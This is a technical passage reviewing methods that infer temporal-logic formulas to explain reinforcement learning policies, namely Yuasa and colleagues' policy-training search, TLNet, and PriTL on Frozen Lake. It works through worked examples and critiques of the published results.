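The pusher, drone and StarCraft II studies divided the traces into groups before searching for formulas, and it was never certain that the groups were strategies. Two methods from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign skip the grouping and describe a whole policy with a single formula. The research group LIRA presents both on its project page, *Explainable and Verifiable Learning*, as ways to infer a policy's objectives. This is more ambitious than describing recorded behaviour, since a formula can be true of everything a robot did without describing what its training rewarded.

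Both methods use formulas of the form "F(task) and G(constraint)", which means that the policy achieves the task at some step and respects the constraint at every step. For a robot that has to cross a room, the formula might be "F(goal) and G(not hazard)". The task and the constraint can each combine several predicates with "and", "or" and "not". The formulas have no "next" or "until", so neither method can express an order of events, such as visiting the office before the rubbish container.

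### Training a policy for each candidate

Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, search for the formula that best explains a given policy, which they call the target policy. They need access to the policy itself, because a trace shows only the action taken at each step. With access, a program can input any state and get the action distribution, which gives the probability of every action. A robot that turns left with a probability of 51% and one that turns left with a probability of 99% may leave the same trace.

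If a formula captures the target policy's objective, a new policy trained for that formula should choose similar actions. The method therefore scores a candidate formula as follows:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that tracks progress. For F(goal) and G(not hazard), it needs a state for "not there yet", one for "goal reached" and a trap state for "constraint violated", which the robot can never leave.
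2. Turn the automaton into a reward. The robot gains reward when it makes progress and loses reward when it enters a trap state. The amount is the robustness of the condition that caused the change. If such changes are rare, add a smaller reward at every step for getting closer to one.
3. Train a new policy on this reward.
4. Discard the formula if the new policy earns too little, because the formula is then probably impossible to satisfy.
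5. Compare the action distributions of the new policy and the target policy in many randomly sampled states.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was also used to compare StarCraft II players with random play. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If the target policy turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the new policy chooses each with probability 0.5, the divergence in that state is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

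The score is a weighted average over the sampled states, and a lower score is better. Each state's weight is proportional to 1 minus the normalized entropy of the target policy's action distribution there. Entropy measures how even the probabilities are, and it is normalized by dividing it by its largest possible value. A state with action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore counts about 18 times as much as one with 0.6 and 0.4. This weighting makes sense because a state where the policy barely prefers one action gives little information about the policy's objective.

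One formula can have many good policies, which complicates the comparison, so Yuasa and colleagues trained three policies per formula for two of their three tasks. According to the paper's text, they kept the policy with the highest entropy, but the pseudocode selects the one closest to the target policy. Selecting the closest policy would make every candidate formula look somewhat better than selecting by entropy would.

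### Catch-all formulas

Running the target policy and counting the traces that satisfy a formula would be a simpler way to score it, but the best scores would go to formulas that join so many predicates with "or" that almost any trace satisfies them. In capture-the-flag, for example, "at some step the player is at the enemy's flag, or near the enemy, or at home" is true of virtually every game, however badly the player plays.

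Training a policy for each formula should prevent this. A policy trained for a catch-all formula earns its reward whatever it does, so training does not favor any action. Its action distributions will then differ most from the target policy's in the states where the target policy most strongly favors certain actions, and these states have the largest weights. Language minimality addressed the same problem for the drone by comparing the traces that the formulas accept, whereas this method compares the policies trained for them.

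### The local search

Training a policy for every possible formula takes a lot of computation, so the method explores only some of them. It represents each formula as a row of bits. Three bits per predicate record whether the predicate is negated, whether it belongs to the task or the constraint, and which of two clauses it is in. Two final bits record whether the task and the constraint each join their clauses with "and" or "or". Every predicate appears exactly once, because no bit can leave one out.

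Two formulas are neighbours if their rows differ in one bit. The search then works as follows:

1. Start from a random formula.
2. Score all its neighbours and move to the best one if it improves on the current formula. Repeat this for up to ten moves.
3. If no neighbour is better, also try the neighbours with their "and" and "or" forms switched.
4. If that fails too, explore the neighbours of the three best neighbours, even though these are worse than the current formula.
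5. Stop when this brings no improvement.

The program runs the whole search several times from different starting points and returns the best formula overall. In an ablation study, removing step 3, removing step 4, and weighting all states equally each stopped the search from finding the right formula.

Yuasa and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In each, they trained a target policy for a known formula, then checked whether the search found that formula.

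| Task | Formula used to train the target policy | Possible formulas | Searches that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | F(at the enemy's flag and enemy not at own flag) and G(not next to the enemy or in own territory) | 640 | 2 of 10 |
| Parking a car | F(at the parking space) and G(not near the other car and not near a wall) | 96 | 3 of 8 |
| Robot navigation | F(at the goal) and G(not in a hazard and not at the vase) | 96 | 6 of 8 |

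For navigation, the paper's text says that 8 of 8 searches succeeded, but its table shows a different formula for the last two. One successful search is enough, because the right formula had the lowest divergence on every task.

The amount of training is hard to justify on tasks this small. Each capture-the-flag search scored between 42 and 73 formulas, and the ten searches together scored 529. At three policies per formula, that is nearly 1,600 training runs, unless the program reused earlier results, compared with 1,920 for all 640 formulas. The eight parking searches scored formulas 257 times in total, although only 96 formulas exist, so without reuse, trying every formula once would have taken less training.

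A local search becomes worthwhile with more predicates, but the need for computing power also grows. Each additional predicate multiplies the number of formulas by at least four, since it can appear with or without "not" and in either the task or the constraint. Eight predicates allow more than 65,000 formulas.

### How well the score recognises an objective

For parking and navigation, the right formula has a divergence of 0.00, while the wrong ones have divergences of a few ten-thousandths. An exact zero is suspicious because two neural networks from separate training runs almost never give identical probabilities, even if they learned the same task. The most likely explanation is that training for the right formula reproduced the target policy, for example because both runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. In that case, the tests show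 that the search can reach the right formula, but not that it would still score best if the two policies came from different runs. Anyone trying to explain an unfamiliar policy will always be comparing policies from different runs.

In the capture-the-flag results, the right formula has a divergence of 8.00 × 10⁻⁸ and the runner-up has 1.46 × 10⁻⁷, less than twice as much. The runner-up only requires leaving one's own territory. (The paper discusses a different formula as second best, which does include capturing the flag, but its divergence is five times that of the actual runner-up.) It is impossible to tell whether a difference of less than a factor of two is a clear win without figures for how much the divergence varies between training runs for the same formula.

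A more realistic test used a second navigation policy. Yuasa and colleagues trained it on an ordinary reward for approaching and reaching the goal and for avoiding hazards, so no candidate formula was the right answer by construction. It reached the goal in about 60% of its runs. The eight searches ended at three formulas:

| Formula | Divergence (× 10⁻⁴) | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| F(goal or not vase) and G(not hazard) | 3.0501 | 1 |
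| F(not goal) and G(not hazard or not vase) | 3.0504 | 5 |
| F(goal or hazard) and G(not vase) | 3.0508 | 2 |

Yuasa and colleagues read the winning formula as "eventually, the robot reaches the goal or does not hit the vase" and consider it reasonable, because the robot sometimes failed to reach the goal and had no reason to avoid the vase. But F(not vase) requires only one step at which the robot is not touching the vase, not that the robot never hits it. The first step of almost any run meets this requirement, so the task half of the formula is nearly always true and only the constraint about hazards is informative.

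The formula in the second row is weaker still. It requires only that the robot be away from the goal at some step, which is true at the start, and that it never be in a hazard and at the vase at the same time, so it is effectively a catch-all. Five of the eight searches ended at this formula, and its divergence is only 0.01% higher than the winning formula's. The third formula describes a task that the robot can complete by driving into a hazard. When the policy had not been trained for one of the candidate formulas, the score hardly distinguished a sensible explanation from a trivial or perverse one.

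The form of the formulas is partly at fault, because each formula must include every predicate, so the vase had to appear even though the reward ignored it. Yuasa and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes a near-optimal policy, and a policy that fails in 40% of its runs is probably not near-optimal.

### Formulas with weights

The group's later method, TLNet, replaces the search with a neural network and works from traces. It takes about two to three minutes per run and does not train any new policies. The formulas are in weighted STL, which Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced in 2021 to express a user's preferences. Each part of a formula has a weight for its importance. The robustness of "A and B" then depends on the robustness values of both A and B, with the more important one contributing more, whereas ordinary STL uses only the smaller value.

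TLNet starts with a formula whose task and constraint each have as many clauses as there are predicates. Each clause joins all the predicates and their negations with "or", and the clauses are joined with "and". With eight predicates, this gives 2 × 8 × 16 = 256 weights. The network's input is the robustness of each predicate at each step, rescaled so that metres and percentages are comparable, and its output is the robustness of the whole formula. Training adjusts the weights so that the output is positive for positive traces and negative for negative ones. Predicates with a weight of 0 drop out, and the formula that remains after training is the explanation.

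A person can read TLNet's weights, unlike those of the policy's own network, because each TLNet weight belongs to a particular predicate in a particular place. TLNet does not use the policy network's weights.

Training works better with smooth functions than with exact minimums and maximums. TLNet therefore replaces the minimum in "and" and "always" with a weighted average that leans towards low values:

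Σ w r e^(−r/σ) / Σ w e^(−r/σ)

Here r stands for the robustness values, w for their weights and σ for a constant, which Yuasa and colleagues set to 0.5. For "or" and "eventually", the minus signs disappear and the average is skewed towards high values. A smaller σ brings the result closer to the true minimum or maximum, but they found that it made training less stable.

Over long traces, this approximation makes "always" and "eventually" behave more like averages, which can change whether a formula counts as satisfied. Suppose a constraint has a robustness of 0.5 at 99 steps and −0.5 at one step, with equal weights. The exact robustness of "always" is −0.5, since the robot broke the constraint once. The smoothed version gives 0.43, so the formula appears to hold by a wide margin. With the signs reversed, a robot that achieves its task at one step out of 100 gets −0.43 for "eventually", although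 the exact value is 0.5.

### Making the formula shorter

The positive traces are 500 runs of the policy, and the negative traces are 500 runs of a random walk. The random walk serves the same purpose as the random StarCraft II player. TLNet sets aside 20% of the traces for evaluation. It then shortens the formula in three ways.

**The predicate filter** removes predicates that behave alike in both sets before training begins. For each predicate, it calculates the share of traces in which the predicate is always true, sometimes true and never true. Suppose the shares are [0.9, 0.1, 0] for the policy and [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] for the random walk. The filter compares the two lists by their cosine similarity:

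- Multiply matching entries and add them up: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- Calculate the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries: √0.82 = 0.906 and √0.46 = 0.678.
- Divide the sum by the product of the lengths: 0.12 / 0.614 = 0.20.

TLNet removes a predicate only if the similarity is at least 0.99, so it keeps this one. If the random walk's shares were [0.85, 0.15, 0], the similarity would be 0.998 and TLNet would remove the predicate. The filter does not measure how long a predicate is true. If a predicate is true for 99 of 100 steps in every run of the policy and for one step in every random walk, both lists are [0, 1, 0], and the filter removes it even though it would have separated the two sets perfectly.

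Two regularisers, which are penalties added to the training loss, discourage repetition. The temporal regulariser penalises predicates that appear in both the task and the constraint. It totals the weights of each predicate's plain and negated versions separately, takes the larger total in the task and the larger total in the constraint, and multiplies them. It then sums these products over all predicates. The disjunctive regulariser penalises entries shared between clauses within the task or within the constraint. For every pair of clauses, it multiplies the two weights of each shared entry and sums the products. In "(0.4 p or 0.1 q) and 0.5 p", the shared entry p gives a penalty of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Such repetition adds nothing in ordinary logic, where "(p or q) and p" means the same as "p".

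**The pruning loop** removes all weights that have reached zero and then the smallest remaining one. It rescales the rest to add up to 1 and retrains the network. It repeats these steps up to 34 times, depending on the task, and stops once the task or the constraint has only one weight left.

In the capture-the-flag test, Yuasa and colleagues switched off one component at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% to 78% without pruning. Removing the filter or the regularisers did not change accuracy, but the formulas varied more between training runs.

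### The formulas that TLNet found

Yuasa and colleagues applied TLNet in three simulated environments. In capture-the-flag, a blue agent plays against a red one on a grid. The researchers trained a separate blue policy for each of four red opponents. One opponent goes for the flag, one hunts the blue agent, one patrols a border, and one mixes the first two behaviours. They trained a fifth policy against the flag-seeking opponent without a reward for eliminating it. In Fetch Push, a robot arm pushes a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. In the navigation task, a robot drives to a goal while another vehicle chases it.

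They ran TLNet ten times for each policy. The table gives the most frequent formula and the share of runs that produced it.

| Policy | Task | Constraint, with weights | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag: red captures | Blue at red's flag | Blue at red's flag (0.30) or red not at blue's flag (0.70) | 60% |
| Flag: red fights | Blue at red's flag | Blue at red's flag (0.33) or blue not next to red (0.67) | 70% |
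| Flag: red patrols | Blue at red's flag | Blue at red's flag (0.52) or red not in blue's territory (0.48) | 70% |
| Flag: red mixes | Blue at red's flag | Blue at red's flag (0.44) or red not at blue's flag (0.56) | 60% |
| Flag: red captures, no reward for eliminating it | Blue at red's flag | Blue at red's flag (0.31) or red not at blue's flag (0.69) | 80% |
| Fetch Push | Block at target | Gripper at block (0.41) or block at target (0.59) | 100% |
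| Navigation | Robot at goal | Robot not at chaser (1.00) | 70% |

The tasks are all correct, and the navigation constraint is the desired one. But six of the seven constraints repeat the task, which the temporal regulariser should prevent. Yuasa and colleagues explain that TLNet gives the task and the constraint equal importance, so it can express a priority between them only by repeating the task in the constraint. The settings suggest a simpler explanation, that the penalty for repetition is too small to have much effect. In the first row, the repeated predicate has a weight of 1 in the task and 0.30 in the constraint, so the penalty is 0.30. TLNet multiplies this by 0.01, so it adds only 0.003 to the loss. The pruning loop also stops once the task is down to one predicate, even if the constraint still has one too many.

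Three of the flag policies have the same formula apart from the weights, which Yuasa and colleagues argue reflect real differences between the policies. Keeping red away from the blue flag has a weight of 0.70 against the opponent that always goes for the flag and 0.56 against the mixed one, and they attribute this to a more defensive policy in the first case. This is plausible, but they do not report how much the weights vary across the ten runs, so the gap could be due to variation between runs.

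The formula for Fetch Push lacks an obvious constraint, that the gripper should not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues say this is probably because the traces contained too little contact with the obstacle. If the random walk seldom touches the obstacle either, the filter will treat the predicate as useless. Comparing a policy with random behaviour therefore misses any safety rule that random behaviour rarely breaks. However, a decision tree trained on the same data produced the formula "the gripper never touches the obstacle" and classified 99% of the traces correctly, which is possible only if nearly every random walk touched the obstacle. That fits Yuasa and colleagues' explanation only if the tree used a different distance for "touching".

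### Measuring conciseness, consistency and strictness

An accurate formula may still be a poor explanation, so Yuasa and colleagues propose three more measures. Each averages a score for the task and a score for the constraint, and a missing part scores 0.

**Conciseness** is defined as 1/m for a part with m predicates. A formula with one predicate in the task and two in the constraint should therefore score (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. All ten Fetch Push runs produced such a formula, but the published score is 0.42. The published scores fit 1/(m + 1) instead, which gives (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 0.42, so the best possible score in the tables is 0.5.

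**Consistency** measures whether repeated training runs produce the same formula. Each part of the formula is scored as the share of runs that gave its most common version, divided by the number of different versions. If all ten runs agree on the task, the task scores 1. If seven runs agree on one constraint and the other three on another, the constraint scores 0.7/2, or 0.35. The average of the two scores is 0.675, which matches the published 0.68 for navigation. The measure ignores the weights, so a run with weights of 0.30 and 0.70 counts as agreeing with a run with weights of 0.70 and 0.30.

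**Strictness** is 1/(P − C + D) for each part, where P is the number of predicates that could appear, C the number of "and"s and D the number of "or"s. An "and" makes a formula harder to satisfy and raises the score, while an "or" lowers it. With P = 8, adding an "or" lowers a part's score only from 0.125 to 0.111, whereas leaving the part out lowers it to 0. The measure also doesn't account for what the predicates mean, so F(not vase) scores the same as F(goal), although almost any run satisfies F(not vase).

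TLNet was compared with three other kinds of method. NN-TLI trains the same network and then deletes every weight that doesn't affect accuracy. STONE keeps only the three or five largest weights. The third is a decision tree that produces ordinary STL. The table gives each method's lowest and highest scores over the seven policies.

| Method | Conciseness | Consistency | Strictness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
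| TLNet | 0.38–0.47 | 0.27–1.00 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.87–0.99 |
| NN-TLI | 0.12–0.31 | 0.05–0.28 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.89–0.97 |
| STONE, top 3 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.08–0.50 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.88–0.97 |
| STONE, top 5 | 0.16–0.30 | 0.09–0.53 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Decision tree | 0.12–0.50 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.04–0.12 | 0.89–0.99 |

TLNet is clearly more concise and consistent than the other network methods, at about the same accuracy. Some of this advantage comes from the measures, which halve the maximum score of any formula that lacks a task or a constraint. For example, the decision tree gave the same formula in every run, but its consistency is only 0.50 where that formula has a single part. TLNet's stopping rule keeps both parts, while STONE often keeps only one.

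NN-TLI's formulas would also look better if they were simplified. For Fetch Push, its task is "the block is at the target, and either the block is at the target or a condition about the obstacle holds". This is logically equivalent to "the block is at the target", which is TLNet's answer, although Yuasa and colleagues report that no other method found it. The same simplification reduces NN-TLI's most frequent task to TLNet's for five of the seven policies.

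Even TLNet's results vary considerably between runs with the same policy and predicates. For four of the five flag policies, at least three runs in ten gave something other than the most common formula. Training TLNet only once would not reveal this variation. Yuasa and colleagues repeat the training and report how often each formula appears, which is a sensible precaution for any method that starts from random weights.

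### Accurate formulas that are false

The accuracy scores do not apply to the formulas as a reader would understand them. For Fetch Push, STONE returned "the block is always at the target", with 97% accuracy. Yuasa and colleagues point out that no run can satisfy this formula, because the robot first has to push the block there. Under the exact rules of STL, the formula would reject every trace, positive and negative, so its accuracy would be about 50%. The 97% must therefore come from the smoothed version, in which "always" is close to an average.

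TLNet's own formula for the task has the same weakness. It requires that, at every step, the gripper is at the block or the block is at the target. Any run that starts with the gripper away from the block violates this immediately, but the published accuracy is 99%. In its poster on TLNet, the group acknowledges that the approximate minimums and maximums affected the constraints. An easy remedy would be to also publish each finished formula's accuracy under the exact rules.

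The three new measures do not detect such problems. Against the mixed opponent, the decision tree returned a formula that includes "the blue agent is always at the red flag", which is absurd for an agent that has to travel there. This formula scores higher than TLNet's on accuracy (0.89 against 0.87) and consistency (1.00 against 0.27), and the two tie on strictness at 0.11. The table gives it a lower conciseness score, 0.17 against 0.39, but the 0.17 seems to be in the wrong row. The tree's five conciseness scores for the flag game match its formulas if the opponents are put in a different order, which gives this formula 0.42. It would then equal or exceed TLNet's formula on every measure.

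None of the measures involves human readers. A short formula may be easier to read than a long one, but experiments are needed to find out whether readers can predict the robot's next move from "0.30 or 0.70". Yuasa and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

### One formula for several strategies

A single formula has to cover every way a policy does its task. The StarCraft II expert sometimes attacked on the ground and sometimes captured a starport and attacked from the air. F(command centre destroyed) covers both strategies without describing either. A formula can express some conditions. For example, G(not open or attack) means that the player attacks whenever the way is open. But each further rule needs another clause, and TLNet's pruning favours shorter formulas.

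This may not matter to someone who wants to know the objective. Both attacks serve the same end, and a policy trained for F(command centre destroyed) might discover both. In that case, the search method would be right to return that formula. It matters more if the strategies have different ends, for example if a robot goes for the flag in most games but hunts its opponent in a few. In the search method, the rarer behaviour may affect only a few of the sampled states and barely change the average. In TLNet, the formula can misclassify the runs that show this behaviour and still have high overall accuracy. Half the traces are positive, so a formula with 87% accuracy could fail on about a quarter of the policy's own runs. Separate error rates for positive and negative traces would show whether this happens.

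TLNet could easily describe separate groups by taking one group's traces as positive and the other groups' traces as negative, as in the pusher study. The choice of negative traces matters because if they came from a random walk, every successful group would probably get the same task. The groups may also be too small, since TLNet used 500 traces of each policy and the StarCraft II expert's groups had only 207 to 245.

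The search method is harder to adapt to a group of traces, because a group has no action distribution. One could compare policies only in the states that occur in the group's traces, or train a new policy to imitate the group and explain that policy instead. *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* describes a method that learns an STL formula and an imitating policy together from demonstrations, so it could in principle start from a group's traces alone. But the formula would then describe the imitating policy, and would be only as reliable as the imitation.

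## Formulas with probabilities for comparing whole policies

TLNet evaluates a formula on individual traces, each of which either satisfies it or does not. This works poorly when outcomes depend heavily on chance. On a slippery floor, a careful policy sometimes ends up in the water and a careless one often avoids it, so no formula about single runs can accept every run of the careful policy and reject every run of the careless one. The StarCraft II study softened its operators to tolerate lapses within a run, and the pusher study allowed a share of runs to be misclassified, but neither kind of formula specifies how many of a policy's runs should succeed.

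*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) includes that share in the formula. Its program, PriTL, learns from whole policies instead of traces. Given a group of desirable policies and a group of undesirable ones, it searches for a short formula that is true of every policy in the first group and of none in the second. An earlier program, described in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (2022), learned simpler formulas from individual states labelled safe or dangerous.

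### Policies as Markov chains

A policy and its environment together form a Markov chain, which is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. In a grid world, each square can be a state. The policy picks the robot's action there, and the rules of the environment determine how likely each neighbouring square is to come next. If the policy needs a memory, for instance of whether the robot has visited a campsite, each state combines the square with the memory's content.

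Probabilistic LTL adds one operator, P, to LTL. The formula P≥0.9[φ] is true of a chain if a run from its starting state satisfies the LTL formula φ with probability at least 0.9. For example, "with probability at least 0.9 the robot reaches the goal without touching water" is written as P≥0.9[(not water) U goal].

Take a chain with three states: start, goal and water. The robot never leaves the goal or the water once it is there. From the start, two policies lead to these probabilities for the next step:

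| Next state | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| goal | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| water | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Let x be the probability that policy A gets the robot to the goal without touching water. The robot reaches the goal at once with probability 0.46. With probability 0.5 it is still at the start, where its probability of success is again x. So x = 0.46 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.92. For policy B, the equation is x = 0.40 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.80. The formula is true of A and false of B.

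A search that used single traces would have had difficulty distinguishing these two policies. Given 100 traces of each, the formula (not water) U goal would on average reject 8 of A's and accept 80 of B's, a misclassification rate of 44%. The formula "true", which accepts every trace, would misclassify 50%.

The P operator can also express that a policy has more than one strategy. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left in half of its runs and on the right in the other half. An ordinary formula can state that it passes on the left or on the right, but that is also true of a robot that always passes on the left. The formula "P≥0.4[F left] and P≥0.4[F right]" is true of the first robot but not the second. Roy and colleagues did not test PriTL on such policies.

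PriTL's formulas may join several P statements with "and" and "or". Joining two statements with "and" bounds the probability of each separately, so the probability that both properties hold in the same run can be lower. In the paper's introductory example, a robot should bring coffee to an office and avoid a decoration, which is written as P≥0.9[F(coffee and F office)] and P≥0.9[G(not decoration)]. Each statement allows failure in up to 10% of runs. If the two failures occur in different runs, the robot may complete both tasks in as few as 80% of runs.

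### How PriTL searches

The search has four steps:

1. List LTL formulas in order of size, building larger ones from smaller ones. Temporal operators may be nested at most two deep, because deeper formulas are hard to read.
2. Calculate the probability of each formula in each Markov chain.
3. Take the lowest probability among the desirable policies and the highest among the undesirable ones. If the first exceeds the second by more than 0.05, put the threshold halfway between them and return the formula. For policies A and B, this gives P>0.86[(not water) U goal].
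4. If no single formula of the current size works, give each one the threshold that classifies the most policies correctly. Score it by the number of correct classifications divided by 1 plus the square root of its size. Then combine the ten best formulas with the others, using "and" and "or".

Probability thresholds could make the list of candidate formulas endless, since P>0.90 and P>0.91 are different operators. *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (2025) describes this problem for a related logic. PriTL avoids it by listing formulas without probabilities and calculating the thresholds afterwards.

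For step 2, PriTL calls PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) explains that such programs check a temporal-logic property against a model of a system that behaves partly at random. PRISM translates the formula into an automaton that tracks progress towards satisfying it, and combines the automaton with the chain so that each state records both the robot's position and that progress. It then solves equations like the one for x by repeated approximation. Starting from x = 0, the equation for policy A gives 0.46, then 0.69, then 0.805, with later values approaching 0.92.

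The minimum gap of 0.05 prevents silly answers. In the office example, the good policy takes a slippery route and reaches the office with probability 0.94, while two bad policies reach it with probabilities 1.0 and 0.95. "Never reaches the office" therefore has probability 0.06 under the good policy and at most 0.05 under the bad ones. Without a minimum gap, P>0.055[G(not office)] would be accepted as a description of good behaviour.

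Three pruning rules shorten the list. Two remove redundant formulas, such as F F a, which means the same as F a, and "and" or "or" formulas whose two sides are equivalent or opposite. The third discards any formula that has probability 0 in every state of every desirable chain, or probability 1 in every state of every undesirable one. This rule checks every state, not just the starting one, because a larger formula such as F φ depends on whether φ holds later in the run. If φ has probability 0 in every state under the desirable policies, so does F φ, and "φ or ψ" is no more probable under them than the shorter ψ.

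Roy and colleagues prove that PriTL finds a formula whenever a single P statement within the limits separates the two groups. The program may miss a combination of statements that separates them, because it tries only combinations that include one of the ten best formulas.

### Complete and incomplete tasks on Frozen Lake

The first case study uses Frozen Lake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a slippery eight-by-eight grid. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and otherwise slips to one side. The map has two campsites, labeled a and b, and several holes, labeled h.

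Roy and colleagues trained policies on tasks written in LTL using Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. Each of the five comparisons included ten desirable policies that had learned a complete task and ten undesirable policies that had learned an incomplete one. Where the table lists two incomplete tasks, five of the undesirable policies had learned each task.

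| Desirable policies' task | Undesirable policies' task | Formula found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a, avoid holes | Reach a | P>0.76[G(not h)] | 1.8 |
| Reach a, avoid holes | Reach a; or avoid holes | P>0.76[(not h) U a] | 3.4 |
| Settle at a, avoid holes | Reach a, avoid holes | P>0.49[F G a], tied with P>0.49[G F a] | 4.9 |
| Keep visiting and leaving a, avoid holes | Settle at a, avoid holes | P>0.5[G F (not a)] | 3.9 |
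| Reach a and b, avoid holes | Reach a, avoid holes; or reach b, avoid holes | P>0.5[F a] and P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 |

Runs of a Markov chain never end, so F G a means that the agent eventually stays at a for good, and G F a that it keeps coming back. (On a finite trace, both would mean only that the agent is at a at the last step.)

Each formula describes something that the undesirable policies lack. The first formula omits the campsite, which both groups reach, so a policy that hides in a safe corner would also satisfy it. In the second comparison, the undesirable group also includes policies that merely avoid holes, so the formula has to include reaching *a*.

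We can infer more about the undesirable policies from the thresholds than the paper states. Every desirable policy fulfilled its task with a probability above 0.99. The threshold in the first comparison, 0.76, is the midpoint between the two groups, so the highest probability among the undesirable policies must have been a little over 0.5. Even the best of them touched a hole in nearly half of its runs. The second comparison has the same threshold, so the policies that had learned only to reach the campsite often touched a hole on the way, which evidently does not end the run. In the third comparison, the threshold is about one half, so the undesirable policies had probabilities near 0 for both formulas. They reached the campsite, then left and never returned, although nothing in their task required them to leave.

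A reader who does not know the midpoint rule will mistake 0.76 for the reliability of the desirable policies and badly underestimate them. Reporting the two probabilities on either side of the threshold would be more informative. The last formula is also less strict than the task it is based on, since a policy could satisfy it while visiting both campsites in only 49% of its runs.

A probability also doesn't distinguish between runs that satisfy a formula for different reasons. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) illustrates this on Frozen Lake with two equally successful paths, one of which satisfies a requirement about resets only vacuously, because the requirement never applied.

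To form each group of ten policies, Roy and colleagues checked the policy every ten episodes during training and kept the first ten versions that succeeded with probability above 0.99. These versions apparently came from a single training run and are probably near copies of each other, so a formula may partly reflect chance features of that run.

### Good and mediocre policies for the same task

In a second test on Frozen Lake, both groups of policies had been trained for the same task. The desirable policies fulfilled it with a probability of at least 0.95, and the undesirable ones with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The samples ranged from 10 to 60 policies, split evenly between the two groups.

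| Task | Formula from the smallest samples | Formula from the largest samples |
|---|---|---|
| (not h) U a | P>0.9[G(not h)] | the same |
| (G F a) or (G F b) | P>0.93[(G F a) or (G F b)] | the same |
| F(a and F b) | P>0.97[F b] | P>0.94[F a] and P>0.97[F b] |
| (G F a) and F b | P>0.92[F b] | P>0.92[G F a] and P>0.95[F b] |

This is closer to what an engineer would want from the method, because the formula can point to a fault that nobody planted. The first row suggests that the mediocre policies fail by falling into holes, not by missing the campsite. The last two rows show that the formula can depend heavily on the number of policies. For the last task, PriTL's formula did not include returning to a until 50 policies were used.

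The third task is to visit a and then b, but neither formula includes the order, probably because of PriTL's stopping rule. Once PriTL has found a combination of size 5, it looks only for smaller formulas. It can build "P>0.94[F a] and P>0.97[F b]" early from two formulas of size 2, and the result has size 5 because P does not count toward size. F(a and F b) also has size 5, so PriTL never tests it, although it separates the two groups by construction.

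The same rule probably accounts for some of the speed. In the slowest comparison of the first test, PriTL tested 476 of the 7,314 possible formulas up to size 5. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the pruning, but under the rule the program would not have needed to test formulas of size 5 at all. PRISM's calculations took 24.05 of the comparison's 24.1 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds per formula. At that rate, the 5.1 million candidates that Roy and Huang later generated with a similar enumeration would take about three days.

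The second case study compares two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets. PriTL found that in one version a particular party is more likely to learn the other's secret first. It found no formula within its limits when the parties exchanged more than five pairs of secrets.

### Doing without a model

PriTL can calculate exact probabilities because the rules of Frozen Lake are known and the chains are small. The chains for the 20 policies in a comparison had between 900 and 3,200 states in total. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that most methods for verifying learned policies also assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and that the combination of chain and automaton can be exponentially larger than the original system.

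Nobody has a table of transition probabilities for a physical robot. A drone simulator can generate any number of next states, but it does not supply the table either. Height, speed and charge also vary continuously, and dividing just six such measurements into ten levels each gives a million states. Where a model does exist, people can also use it to check probabilistic formulas they write themselves, as with the Markov chain that *COOL-MC* (2026) builds for a policy that manages a stock of blood platelets.

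Two tools from 2026 relax the need for a known model, though neither was made to find formulas. *DARSY* (2026) builds a finite model from data on a system with unknown dynamics, then uses it to construct a policy for that system. It accepts only formulas that a run can fulfil in finite time, such as (not h) U a. This excludes G(not h), which a run can never finish fulfilling.

The other tool, *SENTIL* (2026), does not need the finite model. It uses a probabilistic version of STL and estimates a formula's probability from sampled runs, with a confidence interval. PriTL could in principle use these estimates in place of PRISM. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 from one that succeeds with probability 0.90, with 95% intervals that do not overlap, would take about 400 runs of each. Twenty policies would take about 8,000 runs, fewer than the 10,000 flights in the drone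 study.

However, testing 476 formulas on 20 policies produces 9,520 intervals, of which nearly 500 would be expected to miss the true value, so the search would need stricter intervals and more runs. Formulas such as G F a also could not be tested this way, because no finite run can show whether they hold.

### Doing without labels

PriTL also requires someone to have already divided the policies into good and bad. In Roy and Huang's method, a teacher supplies labels on request, but only for single traces, and the formulas contain no probabilities.

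In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) compare whole policies without labels or a model. They study sets of policies that balance several objectives, such as speed and energy use, in different ways. A neural network turns each of 50 runs per policy into three numbers, and the average over the runs gives the policy a position in a space of behaviours. The method then flags pairs of policies that have nearly the same scores but lie far apart in this space. In a simple test, it separated submarines that went left for treasure from submarines that went right, which could not be told from their scores.

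Among 160 policies for a simulated hopping robot, one flagged pair included a policy that lunges forward with its torso and another that stays upright and moves smoothly. For a simulated running robot, the difference between the flagged policies was hard to see. The averaging can misrepresent policies with several strategies. If a submarine went left in half of its runs and right in the rest, its average path would be somewhere in the middle.

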